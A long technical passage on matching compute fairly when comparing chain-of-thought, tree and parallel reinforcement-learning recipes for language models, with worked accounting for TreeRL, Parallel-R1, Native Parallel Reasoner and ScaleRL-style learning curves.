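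The comparison by Kim and colleagues shows how much the choice of unit can change the result. Their method, Pilot-Commit, generates 16 rollouts per question for three times as many questions as it needs, then 48 more for each question that looks neither too easy nor too hard. Their version of DAPO generates 64 rollouts for each of the initial questions before filtering. Both train on batches of the same size as ordinary GRPO. The table shows how much training each method took to reach 57.0% average accuracy with the 14-billion-parameter model. The rollout totals are published, and the other rows are calculated from the published settings and step times.

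| Cost to reach 57.0% | GRPO | DAPO | Pilot-Commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update steps | 500 | 200 | 175 |
| Questions drawn, with repeats | 64,000 | 77,000 | 67,000 |
| Rollouts | 4.10 million | 4.92 million | 2.15 million |
| Operations, GRPO = 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Hours on 64 processors | 34.4 | 25.2 | 14.5 |

The row for operations uses the 2N and 6N rule and assumes equal response lengths. DAPO needs 60% fewer steps than GRPO but 20% more rollouts, so the same two runs can make DAPO look much better or somewhat worse, depending on the unit. It is also better in operations and hours, because a rollout that the program samples and discards takes only a quarter as much compute as one it trains on. Pilot-Commit is better in every row except questions.

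Length caps are easier to overlook. Most runs cut off a response at some maximum length, and a response that loses its ending usually scores as wrong. A cap of 8,192 tokens would rarely affect chains that average 3,000 tokens but would cut off many trees that average 6,000, so the tree arm would partly learn to write less. Raising the cap for only one arm creates another difference between them. A team should choose a cap that responses in either arm rarely reach, and report how often they reached it. In some of their runs, Liu, Li and colleagues instead saw responses lengthen until they hit the maximum, which increased the compute used in every step.

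Idle hardware affects only the last two units, hours and elapsed time. In ordinary synchronous training, the update waits for the slowest rollout. *DORA* (2026) reports that the longest 1% of responses were more than ten times the median length, and that extra processors do not shorten this tail. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) found that idle and underused processors took up 17–40% of the processor-hours in each step. Their system starts training on finished rollouts while the others are still running, and it ran up to 1.36 times as fast without changing what the model learns from. An arm could therefore get a third more training per hour because of better scheduling rather than its reasoning paradigm.

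### TreeRL, a comparison matched on generated tokens

TreeRL is a good test of these distinctions because its two arms use nearly equal training compute when measured in one unit and very different amounts when measured in another. Both arms learn to write ordinary chains, but the problem of counting compute is the same as for written trees.

Hou and colleagues describe their sampler with four numbers, (M, N, L, T). It starts with M complete responses and runs for L rounds. In each round, it picks N branching points in each of those responses and generates T new continuations from each point. This gives M × (1 + N × L × T) responses, so the setting used in training, (6, 2, 1, 2), produces 6 × 5 = 30. The sampler branches at the most uncertain tokens, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, and skips tokens near the end of the response.

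On a set of 500 olympiad-level problems, a tree of this size used 22,268 tokens per question, 12% more than the 19,858 used by 16 independent chains, and produced nearly twice as many responses. The tree produced at least one correct response for 56.9% of the problems, compared with 52.4% for the chains. Branching at random points instead used 24,213 tokens per question and reached 54.8%.

The tree also supplies a reward for each step. A step's value is the share of correct answers among the responses that pass through it. Its reward is the difference between this value and the average for the whole question, plus the difference between this value and that of the previous step. If 50% of all responses are correct, 60% of those through the previous step and 100% of those through this one, the reward is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The program then divides this reward by the square root of the number of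 responses that share the step, because training processes the shared text once for each of them.

After training, the tree-sampled models scored higher than the chain-sampled ones on average over six benchmarks, by 2.1, 2.9 and 1.3 points for the three starting models. The largest gap was for Qwen-2.5-14B, which averaged 44.5 with tree sampling and 41.6 with chain sampling.

The match in generated tokens doesn't extend to the update. The chains average about 1,240 tokens. If the 30 tree responses are equally long, the model trains on about 37,200 tokens per question, compared with 19,858 for the chain arm. The rule then gives

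- tree: 2N × 22,268 + 6N × 37,200 ≈ 268,000N
- chains: 8N × 19,858 ≈ 159,000N

or about 1.7 times as many operations for the tree arm at every step. This is only a rough estimate, because the token counts come from a test before reinforcement learning, but at equal compute the chain arm would have had something like 70% more steps.

In an ablation, Hou and colleagues trained a model on only 16 of the 30 tree responses, and its average fell by 3.2 points to 41.3, just under the chain arm's 41.6. With the number of trained responses equal, the advantage disappeared, even though the model still had the step-by-step rewards. They conclude that tree search helps partly by allowing more training for the same sampling budget. This is useful where generation is the bottleneck, but it did not save them time, because current generation software handles branching badly and their sampler ran about half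 as fast as independent sampling.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Two arms can use the same number of operations in different ways. In the invented example, the chain arm needs another 0.92 billion tokens to match the tree arm's operations. It could use them by running for 600 steps, or by running for 300 steps with either 16 rollouts per question or 256 questions per step. All three options take the same compute, but their scores may differ.

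The most thorough study of this choice is by Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, who spent about 120,000 processor-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They write the budget as

C = (questions per step) × (rollouts per question) × (steps)

and varied questions per step from 32 to 1,024 and rollouts per question from 8 to 2,048. The best number of rollouts per question rose with the budget and then levelled off. Small groups improved quickly and stalled early, while large ones started slowly and went on improving. On problems that the starting model solved 30–60% of the time, 512 rollouts eventually did best. On problems it almost never solved, the best number was lower, apparently because large groups spend so much on questions that give no signal. Questions per step mattered less on the easier set, where changing them moved the final reward by 1.9%,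 compared with 9.2% for rollouts. On the hard set, the two mattered about equally.

The size of the training set also limits what extra rollouts can do. Performance kept improving up to 512 rollouts per question with 6,000 problems, but only up to 256 with 500 problems, where 512 led to overfitting. *ToTRL* uses 1,440 puzzles, which is closer to the smaller set, so giving a control there more rollouts might help less than we would expect from the arithmetic.

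Cheng and colleagues count rollouts because nobody can predict token totals when planning a run. When they repeated the analysis in tokens, they got nearly the same curve. This is expected when every run uses the same kind of response, because the average response length converts rollouts into tokens. Chain and tree arms have no common conversion rate, so the choice to count rollouts shouldn't carry over to comparisons between them.

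Theory doesn't settle the question. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound that strongly favours more questions over more rollouts per question when every rollout uses the same compute. But the bound concerns how well results on a sample carry over to new questions. The experiments of Cheng and colleagues also capture how fast the model learns, including how progress on some problems can undo progress on others. They found that larger groups of rollouts per question reduced this interference.

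Other 2026 work does not give every question the same number of rollouts. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) and *CERO* (2026) both fix the total number of rollouts for the whole run and give more of them to the questions the model is likely to learn most from, at the points in training when it is likely to learn from them. If one arm of a comparison uses such a scheme, the other needs to use it too.

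Scoring can also use part of the compute budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) splits the total into generation, updating and reward evaluation. When simple rules checked the answers, the best runs with a 3-billion-parameter model used about 72% of the budget for updates. When a second model graded the reasoning, the best share for updates was about 44%, because the grader used part of the same total. Wilhelm and Kao ask researchers to report the three parts separately. If a tree method uses a model to judge branches during training, that model's operations should count toward the tree method's training compute.

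The division of compute between rollouts per question and updates can even reverse a result. Liu, Li and colleagues compared GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a second model grades every token the student writes. When the grader was an outside model rather than a GRPO-trained copy of the student, and both methods used eight rollouts per question, GRPO was generally more accurate for the same number of operations. But when they cut distillation with an outside grader to one rollout per question, which gave it eight times as many updates, it overtook GRPO on mathematics, though not on programming tasks or mixtures of subjects.

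The chain-of-thought control therefore needs a small search over allocations. In the invented example, the team could train the three equal-compute versions and pick the best on a separate validation set before looking at the test results. It should give the tree arm the same number of tries. The learning rate has to change along with the batch size. Cheng and colleagues got the best results when they scaled it with the square root of the number of rollouts per step, so the two versions with doubled batches would need a rate about 1.4 times higher. If the team kept the old rate, it could reject a good allocation because the learning rate was wrong.

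## Accounting for training in several stages

The invented run in the last section had a single stage of 300 reinforcement learning steps. Training for a new paradigm usually takes more than one stage. Before the main training, a model that has never written a parallel block needs a cold start to learn the format, and often a warm-up on easy questions to learn to use it consistently. Either of these early stages can raise scores by itself, so if the control gets only the main stage, the comparison isn't matched, even if the team counted that stage's tokens carefully.

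The remedy is bookkeeping. For each arm, the team keeps a ledger with an entry for every stage, recording:

- the questions, and how often the arm saw them
- who or what wrote the example answers, if there were any
- the reward
- the update steps, the rollouts, and the tokens generated and trained on
- any other model that the team trained or ran only to produce data

Every entry for the new method then needs a counterpart in the control, or a stated reason for leaving it out.

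The source of the answers gets its own entry because it hardly affects the compute total. A few thousand examples from a strong model take little computation to generate or train on, but they transfer some of what that model learned in a far larger training run. Two arms can therefore use almost the same number of operations even though only one was trained on a strong model's answers.

### The three stages of *Parallel-R1*

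*Parallel-R1* starts from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. The new format uses one pair of tags to enclose a whole parallel block, another to enclose each path inside it, and a third to enclose the summary.

For the cold start, Zheng and colleagues generated examples in this format by prompting a teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight Qwen model already trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek's much larger R1. The teacher produced correctly formatted parallel solutions for 83.7% of the 7,472 training questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but for none of 17,916 harder problems from the DAPO set (which shares its name with the GRPO variant). They therefore taught the format on easy questions, keeping only the short solution that the teacher writes after its long private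 thinking. The student trained on these solutions for 58 steps of 128 examples, or about one pass through the data.

The warm-up used reinforcement learning on the same GSM8K questions for 35 steps, with 1,024 questions per step and five rollouts per question. A rollout earned +1 if it had the right answer and at least one parallel block, and −1 otherwise, so a correct answer in a plain chain earned −1. The main stage then ran for 300 steps on the DAPO problems, with 512 questions per step, eight rollouts per question and a reward for accuracy alone.

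The rollouts come to

- warm-up: 35 × 1,024 × 5 = 179,200
- main stage: 300 × 512 × 8 = 1,228,800

so the warm-up accounts for 12.7% of the total. It accounts for 10.4% of the reinforcement learning steps and 18.9% of the questions drawn. Its share of the tokens is probably smaller, because easy problems have short solutions. If the warm-up responses were a third as long as the later ones, it would be under 5%.

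There were two chain-of-thought controls, both trained with GRPO. One had only the main stage, and the other had reinforcement learning on GSM8K first. The ledger for the better-matched control looks like this:

| Stage | *Parallel-R1* | Chain control with warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 58 supervised steps on teacher-written parallel solutions | Nothing |
| GSM8K warm-up | 179,200 rollouts, rewarded for a correct answer with a parallel block | Reinforcement learning on the same questions, no parallel blocks |
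| Main stage on DAPO | 1,228,800 rollouts, rewarded for accuracy | The same training, in chains |
| Average on four mathematics tests | 48.9 | 45.3 |

The control without a warm-up averaged 45.1. The abstract reports "8.4% accuracy improvements" over this model, which is the relative gain from 45.1 to 48.9, or 3.8 points. The lead over the control with the warm-up is 3.6 points. Percentages in this literature need checking every time, because Wu and colleagues instead use "24.5%" for a gain in points, which would be 61% in relative terms.

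### What the warm-up control rules out

Extra practice on easy questions does not explain the lead. In the second control, the GSM8K warm-up raised the chain model's average by only 0.2 points. Zheng and colleagues deserve credit for running this control, which many papers lack.

They also trained a parallel model that had the cold start but skipped the warm-up. With this arm, the four averages form a square:

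| | No GSM8K warm-up | GSM8K warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, no cold start | 45.1 | 45.3 |
| Parallel, with cold start | 46.6 | 48.9 |

The warm-up added 2.3 points to the parallel model. Zheng and colleagues argue that without it, a model has to learn when to branch and how to solve harder problems at the same time. That is plausible, since a chain model has no new behavior to learn. But the two warm-ups also used different rewards, and there seems to have been only one training run per cell, so a difference of a point or two may be due to chance.

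Only the models in the bottom row of the table were trained on the teacher's examples. No cell in the table separates the effect of the parallel format from the effect of that training.

The prompts also differ: the chain model got one sentence asking it to think step by step, while the parallel model got a page of instructions on when to consider several approaches and how to summarize them. When Zheng and colleagues trained the parallel model without those instructions, its average fell to 47.1, which cut its lead over the warmed-up control from 3.6 points to 1.8. Some of that loss may be specific to parallel thinking, because the instructions explain the format. Still, the control's prompt should be written with equal care, perhaps asking the model to consider another method and check its result before answering.

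### How much the teacher could explain

After the 58 supervised steps and before any reinforcement learning, the parallel model averaged 36.0. Calculating how much of this came from the examples requires the untrained model's score, but the published figures for that score differ widely. The September 2025 preprint gives 6.6 in its results table and 4.6 in its text, while a third-party summary of the version that Zheng and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 gives 27.2.

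| Untrained Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 1.3 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 13.9 | 6.6 |
| Summary of the ICLR version | 5.5 | 10.0 | 39.3 | 54.0 | 27.2 |

The model is the same, so either the way of testing it must have changed or one set of figures is wrong. The higher scores are easier to believe, because it would be odd for a modern base model to gain 63 points on MATH from a single pass through grade-school word problems. Both sources give the same scores for the reinforcement-learned models, so the comparison between parallel and chain training is unaffected. However, if the higher scores are right, the gain from the whole recipe falls from 42.3 points to 21.7.

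Using the higher baseline, the cold start added about nine points on average. Most of the gain came from MATH, where the score rose from 54.0 to 76.6, while AIME 2024 barely changed (10.0 to 10.6). The model therefore learned more from the examples than how to use the tags. It may have learned some mathematics, or just how to finish a solution and state the answer where the checker reads it.

A head start like this may not survive 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The chain control reached 83.5 on MATH without any teacher, well above the cold-started model's 76.6, so reinforcement learning alone can supply whatever the teacher's examples supplied on that test. In the square above, the cold start and the parallel format together added 1.5 points without the warm-up, so the teacher's examples can't have added much more than that unless the format lowered the score.

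However, the parallel model's full lead appeared only after the warm-up, and no chain model trained on the teacher's examples went through a warm-up. Such a model might also have gained 2.3 points there. The teacher probably explains some but not all of the 3.6 points. That is a guess, but one more training run would make it possible to measure the teacher's share.

### The missing arm

The cold start can't simply be removed from the parallel arm. According to the same summary of the work by Zheng and colleagues, a model trained without it almost never used parallel blocks. The control has to gain a cold start instead:

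1. Give the same teacher the same GSM8K questions and ask for ordinary step-by-step solutions.
2. Keep only the short final solution, as for the parallel examples, and filter both sets by the same rule for correctness. If a question drops out of one set, drop it from the other.
3. Train Qwen3-4B-Base on the chains for 58 steps of 128 examples, with the same learning rate schedule.
4. Run the 35-step warm-up with a reward for accuracy, and then the 300 steps on DAPO.

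A parallel example contains at least two paths and a summary, so it is longer than a chain for the same question and may show the student two methods instead of one. A stricter control would therefore train the student on two separately written chains per question. These would contain about as much of the teacher's mathematics as the parallel arm's examples, but nothing would join the two solutions.

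Matching the compute of this stage matters much less. Suppose the teacher generates 5,000 tokens per question, including its thinking, each training example has 500 tokens, and each rollout has 1,000 (all three lengths are invented). Generating the examples and training on them would take about 1.5% as many operations as the two reinforcement learning stages.

If the tutored chain model scored about 48.9, the advantage of *Parallel-R1* would come from having a teacher, whereas a score of about 45.3 would leave parallel training with a real lead of about 3.6 points, apart from any effect of the prompt. The run is feasible, since training the main parallel model took about three and a half days on eight processors, according to the summary.

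One asymmetry would remain, because the teacher couldn't write valid parallel solutions to the harder DAPO problems but could presumably write chains for many of them. Someone testing the paradigm should withhold those chains from the control, but someone choosing which model to build should allow them, since the availability of good examples is an advantage of chains.

### Equal stages can be unfair

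Accounting for the training stages also undermines a smaller conclusion in *Parallel-R1*. With the accuracy reward, the variant that isolates the paths by altering attention averaged 47.1, against 48.9 for the unaltered model. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that changes to the architecture can harm reinforcement learning.

But the two models had different training. The altered one had 230 supervised steps instead of 58, and no warm-up on the easy questions of GSM8K. Without the warm-up, the unaltered model averaged 46.6, half a point below the altered one. With the warm-up, the altered model's average fell to 38.5. Isolating the paths therefore did visible harm only with the warm-up, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to superficial patterns during that stage.

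A rule that every arm must pass through identical stages would therefore have lowered the altered model's score by 8.6 points. It could also hurt a chain-of-thought control made to copy the *ToTRL* schedule. The arms need the same total budget and access to the same data and teachers. Each should be free to skip a stage that hurts it and use the compute elsewhere, provided the team makes that choice using separate validation problems. In *Parallel-R1*, the chain-of-thought control did very slightly better with the warm-up than without it, so reporting either version would have supported the same conclusion.

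### Does a temporary parallel stage raise the ceiling?

*Parallel-R1* claims that training a model to think in parallel is worthwhile even if the model later mostly stops doing so. Zheng and colleagues call parallel thinking used this way a "mid-training exploration scaffold".

The researchers trained the altered-attention model for 200 steps with an alternating reward. Eight of every ten steps rewarded accuracy alone. The other two gave a reward of 1.2 for a correct answer with a parallel block and 1.0 for one without. This small bonus applied to only 40 of the 200 steps, but it kept parallel blocks common. After step 200, they rewarded accuracy alone. The model then used fewer and fewer parallel blocks, while its accuracy on the 2025 AIME kept rising, to a peak of 25.6%. The researchers think the early push to explore led the model to a better region of possible strategies, where ordinary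 training could take over.

The reported gain is 42.9% over the baseline. Since 25.6 ÷ 1.429 ≈ 17.9, the baseline must have scored about 17.9%. Neither chain model in the main results did:

| AIME 2025 baseline | Score | Relative gain of 25.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by "42.9%" | 17.9 | 42.9% |
| GRPO on DAPO | 14.8 | 73% |
| GRPO on GSM8K, then DAPO | 13.3 | 92% |

The most likely explanation is that 17.9 is the highest point on the chain model's training curve and 14.8 is its score at the end of the main experiment. Both figures in the comparison would then be peaks, which is at least fair, although choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates any model's result. The baseline may instead have run for longer than 300 steps. The figure could also be a mix-up, because the *parallel* model without the GSM8K warm-up also scored 17.9 on this test. However, the ICLR abstract by Zheng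 and colleagues describes the comparison as "over the sequential RL baseline", which should rule that out.

In describing the experiment, the preprint labels only the 25.6 as a peak, and it doesn't report the baseline's score or how many steps the baseline ran. Readers therefore can't confirm that the two had equal training. The first 200 steps alone used 819,200 rollouts, and if the peak came after step 300, the model had already received more main-stage training than any model in the main results.

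The wording has also become broader. In the preprint's abstract, the 42.9% is an improvement "on AIME25". The ICLR abstract omits the test's name, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for an average over several tests. It comes from one competition with 30 problems. With 16 attempts at each problem, the gap between 17.9% and 25.6% is the difference between 86 and 123 correct answers out of 480.

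Even with equal steps, the scaffold arm would differ from a chain baseline in three ways besides the temporary reward. It had 230 supervised steps on the teacher's examples, and its attention was altered. The second phase also seems to have been a new run from a saved model, since Zheng and colleagues shifted its curve by 200 steps to line it up with the first. Restarting can itself affect the result, because their version of GRPO penalizes a model for drifting away from a frozen reference copy. If the new run adopted the 200-step model as its reference, the model could move further than one trained without a break.

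A proper test of the scaffold needs at least two more arms, both trained for accuracy throughout, with a restart at step 200 and the same total number of steps. One is the tutored chain model described above. The other is the same altered-attention model with the same cold start, so that only the bonus is missing. Part of this second arm already exists. At the end of the main experiment, the altered model scored 17.7 on the 2025 AIME with the accuracy reward and 19.0 with the alternating one. The 1.3-point gain from the bonus could still grow after the bonus stops, as the claim requires, but nobody has trained the accuracy-only model for long enough to find out.

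If the scaffold passed that test, researchers could add a third arm to check whether the benefit is specific to parallel thinking. This arm would encourage variety during the first 200 steps in another way, such as sampling the chains at a higher temperature (a setting that makes the model's word choices more random). If it did as well, the benefit would come from early exploration in general.

According to the third-party summary, Zheng and colleagues are more careful in the body of the conference version, where they call the scaffold result preliminary and the switch at step 200 an empirical choice. They have also made the result easier to check. Their repository includes a training script for the experiment, and the first author's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, TongZheng1999, offers the model saved at the switch as *Parallel-R1-Unseen_Step_200*. This model covers only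 the scaffold arm, so the chain arm would still have to be trained from the beginning.

### Native Parallel Reasoner, a cold start without a teacher

Wu and colleagues avoid the teacher problem by having the model write its own examples. Their method, Native Parallel Reasoner, has three stages:

1. Reinforcement learning teaches a copy of the model to use the parallel format. Badly formatted responses lose up to two points, and well-formatted ones earn +1 or −1 for the answer.
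2. This copy answers the training questions many times. The program keeps the responses that are both correct and well formatted, and a fresh copy of the original model learns from them by supervised training.
3. The fresh copy goes through reinforcement learning with paths that really do run in parallel.

The compute total should include the first copy, even though it never becomes part of the final model. Counting only the stages the final model went through would leave out an entire reinforcement learning run, with responses of up to 30,000 tokens, and all the sampling that followed. "Teacher-free" is accurate in that no outside model was involved, but Wu and colleagues trained the first copy to act as a teacher.

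Wu and colleagues also found an accounting error that could affect any parallel method. The generation software they started from measured a response by its longest branch, so three branches of 2,000 tokens counted as 2,000 tokens instead of 6,000, and runs could exceed their token limit unnoticed. They changed the software to count every branch. A study that relied on the old count would understate the training budget of its parallel arm by a factor of roughly the number of branches.

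The controls are better than those in *Parallel-R1* in one respect, because the chain arm gets a supervised stage of its own on the same 8,000 questions. These are the averages over eight tests for models that began as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which scored 63.7 untrained:

| Training | Chain | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, same 8,000 questions | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| Supervised, examples from the earlier Multiverse project | – | 50.1 |
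| Followed by reinforcement learning | 62.0 | 65.0 |

Multiverse, an earlier parallel reasoner, learned from examples that its developers had converted from the chains of stronger models. Changing the source of the parallel examples moved the average by 8.9 points, while changing the paradigm moved it by 0.8. The two sets of examples also cover different questions, so the 8.9-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote them. The difference is still a strong reason to distrust any comparison where only one arm has a cold start or the arms learn from different collections. Here the outside examples were worse, so an unmatched cold start can bias a comparison against the new paradigm as easily as in its favor.

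All three supervised models scored below the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whereas the cold start in *Parallel-R1* improved its base model. This may be because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through extensive training that a few thousand examples could disturb, and the base model had not.

The account of the last training stage is incomplete. The results table lists the supervised *parallel* model as the starting point for both reinforcement learning runs, but the text describes the control as trained purely in sequence. If the table is right, the control had to switch back to chains after learning to work in parallel, which could have lowered its score. If the text is right, the control started 0.8 points behind. Wu and colleagues don't give the number of steps for either run. The learning rules also differed. The parallel run discarded malformed rollouts before each update. It also dropped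 the usual clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability, because clipping interfered with learning the tags. The 3.0-point lead after reinforcement learning therefore comes from a less well-matched comparison than the 0.8-point lead before it.

The weaker starting model, Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, gained 24.5 points on average. Supervised training on correct solutions accounted for 19.0 of those points, raising the average from 39.9 to 58.9, and reinforcement learning added the remaining 5.5. On the stronger model, chains did almost as well as parallel paths at the supervised stage. If the weaker model had been trained on its own correct chains instead, it might well have made most of the same gain.

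## Comparing learning curves instead of single endpoints

Even when both arms use the same number of operations across all stages of training, a single final score per arm compares them only at that compute budget. One arm may have stopped improving long before the end while the other was still improving, so the ranking might have been different with half or twice the budget.

To find out, the team can compare whole learning curves, which plot score against training compute:

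1. Save checkpoints (copies of the weights) from both arms at the same running totals of compute, for example at every tenth of the budget.
2. Score each checkpoint on validation questions that appear in neither the training set nor the final test.
3. Plot both curves with compute on a logarithmic axis, so that every doubling takes up the same width.
4. Keep training the control well past the match point, to at least twice the budget.
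5. Note how much compute the control needs to reach the new method's score, if it ever does.

If the control catches up at 1.5 times the budget, the new paradigm saves a third of the training compute but doesn't give a better model. If the control levels off below the new paradigm's score, training longer with the old method can't close the gap, at least with those settings.

### The ScaleRL formula

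The largest study of such curves is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), mostly on a model with eight billion weights that was learning mathematics. They combined the best settings they found into a recipe called ScaleRL. Their formula for the course of a training run is

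R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R(C) is the share of correct answers after an amount of compute C. The other symbols are fixed numbers for each run:

- R₀ is the score before training.
- A is the asymptote, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B controls how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

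The curve is S-shaped (a sigmoid) on a logarithmic axis. The parameter A is the best performance the model can reach with this kind of training, and C_mid and B describe how quickly it gets there.

In an invented example, a chain arm and a tree arm both start at 40%, with B = 1. The chain arm has an asymptote of 60% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours. The tree arm has an asymptote of 70% and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the chain arm scores 40 + 20 / (1 + 1) = 50% and the tree arm scores 40 + 30 / (1 + 4) = 46%.

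| GPU-hours | Chain arm | Tree arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| 2,000 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| 5,000 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 10,000 | 58.2 | 61.4 |
| 20,000 | 59.0 | 65.0 |
| No limit | 60.0 | 70.0 |

A team with 2,000 GPU-hours would report that chains win by 3.3 points, while a team with 20,000 would report that trees win by 6, even though both matched compute perfectly. The chain arm would never reach the 61.4% that the tree arm reaches at 10,000 GPU-hours, however long it trained.

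If the tree arm instead had the same 60% asymptote and an earlier midpoint, it would lead at every budget, but with more training the chain arm could reach any score the tree arm had reached. A single endpoint can't show which of these two kinds of lead the tree arm has.

### What moved the curves in ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run and continuing the run to 16,000. The later scores followed the predicted curve closely. For their longest run, they fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours and continued to 100,000, and the match was again close. Each point on a curve was the average accuracy over 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because early scores rise quickly and less regularly.

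These predictions worked for stable recipes. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve cannot predict.

Several of the fitted curves cross. ScaleRL normally limits responses to about 14,000 tokens and uses a batch size of 768. Changing either setting gave the following results:

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 0.610 |
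| Limit of 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Batch size 512 | 2,818 | 0.605 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 0.645 |

Longer responses slowed learning at first but raised the final score. Small batches sped up early progress but lowered the final score. Comparing runs at a single endpoint could therefore be badly misleading. According to the formula with the published values, the standard run had made 90% of its eventual gain at 8,000 GPU-hours, while the run with the longer response limit had made only 34%.

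Three repeats of the standard run gave asymptotes that varied by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues suggest an error margin of ±0.02. The difference of 0.005 between batch sizes 512 and 768 is therefore too small to distinguish from variation between runs. The 0.035 gain from longer responses is more convincing, but not conclusive, because each of the two asymptotes could be off by 0.02.

Numerical precision made a much larger difference. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio between the two. Using more precise 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. With the rest of the ScaleRL recipe in place, removing this fix made little difference to the eight-billion-weight model, although a larger model still benefited from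 it. An ordinary baseline can therefore seem to have reached its limit because of rounding error. If a team applied the fix only in the code for its new paradigm, it could report a nine-point gain unrelated to reasoning.

Trees and parallel paths usually take more tokens than chains, so they may behave like the run with the 32,000-token limit, trailing for most of a feasible compute budget and leading later. Lower scores early in training are therefore weak evidence against them, even at equal compute. Higher scores late in training are also ambiguous, because the longer limit raised the asymptote in that run even though the paradigm stayed the same. The chain control should have the same response limit as the tree arm, even if its responses are short at first.

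Khatri and colleagues compared training recipes that differed in loss function, batch size and other settings, and every ScaleRL run used ordinary chain-of-thought. Their method offers a way to compare reasoning paradigms, but their results are not evidence that tree-of-thought or parallel thinking has a higher performance ceiling.

### When a run is too short to show its ceiling

Few teams can run each arm for 16,000 GPU-hours, and in a shorter run, curves with very different ceilings can fit the same data. Suppose a model has gained 10 points and is gaining about 3.5 points per doubling of compute. Under the ScaleRL formula, it could be halfway to a ceiling 20 points above its starting score (with B = 1) or a quarter of the way to a ceiling 40 points above it (with B = 0.67). Both curves have the same height and slope at that point.

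*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which mainly studies small chess models, avoids estimating the ceiling for this reason. It replaces the sigmoid with the straight line that approximates it before it levels off:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and every tenfold increase in compute adds b to the score. This log-linear law has only two fitted numbers, but it can't hold at arbitrarily high compute, because it eventually predicts scores above 100%.

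In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both laws on a model with 14 billion weights. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The two laws were often almost indistinguishable over those first steps, so the early fits could not reliably show which law would suit which copy. After step 200, the mathematics copy stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed copy levelled off on several tests, as the sigmoid predicted.

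Predictions for mathematics tests remained accurate up to about twice the compute used to fit the curves. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable, and scores on individual tests were harder to predict than their average. Predictions for puzzles like those in *ToTRL* will probably also be less reliable, unless the validation puzzles closely resemble the training puzzles.

The estimated ceilings were even less reliable. The mixed copy scored 36.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, at step 200. Its estimated ceiling was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in steps. For the mathematics copy, the fit gave a ceiling of 100% on the same test, with a midpoint more than a million GPU-hours away. Ceilings estimated from runs this short are not a reliable way to compare two paradigms.

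The straight line is more useful for planning how far to extend the control. If the control keeps gaining at a steady rate, it needs

extra compute factor = 2^(lead ÷ points gained per doubling)

to catch up. The fits by Cheng, Huang and colleagues imply that the mixed copy gained about 6.6 points per doubling on the 2024 AIME, while the mathematics copy gained about 1.9 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. At those rates, a control that was three points behind would catch up with 1.4 times the compute on the AIME but would need three times the compute on MATH500. Extrapolation may be good enough for the AIME. On MATH500, the team would have to run the training.

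### How far plain training continues

Studies of new paradigms usually stop training their controls earlier than plain training runs do. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a chain-of-thought model with 1.5 billion parameters for 4,380 steps, using ordinary GRPO with one stage and fixed settings. Its average on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9%, and they report steady improvement with no plateau. The run used about nine million rollouts, compared with 1.2 million in the main stage of *Parallel-R1*. The models differ in size and starting point, so the chain-of-thought control in *Parallel-R1* might not have kept improving for as long, but 300 steps are too few to show when it would have stopped improving.

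JustRL also shows how late a difference can appear. It compares its plain recipe with two variants, one that adds a penalty for very long responses and another that adds both the penalty and a more lenient answer checker. On the 2024 AIME, the curves separated only after about 2,000 steps. The plain recipe then reached 55%, while the variants levelled off at 50% and 45%. A comparison that ended at step 1,500 would have shown little difference between them.

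Other recipes do level off. In ProRL, another 2025 project, a model of the same size had plateaued by step 3,000. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point in two arms, one keeping ProRL's 16 rollouts per question and the other using 512.

| Further training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
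| 16 rollouts, 225 steps | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 steps | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
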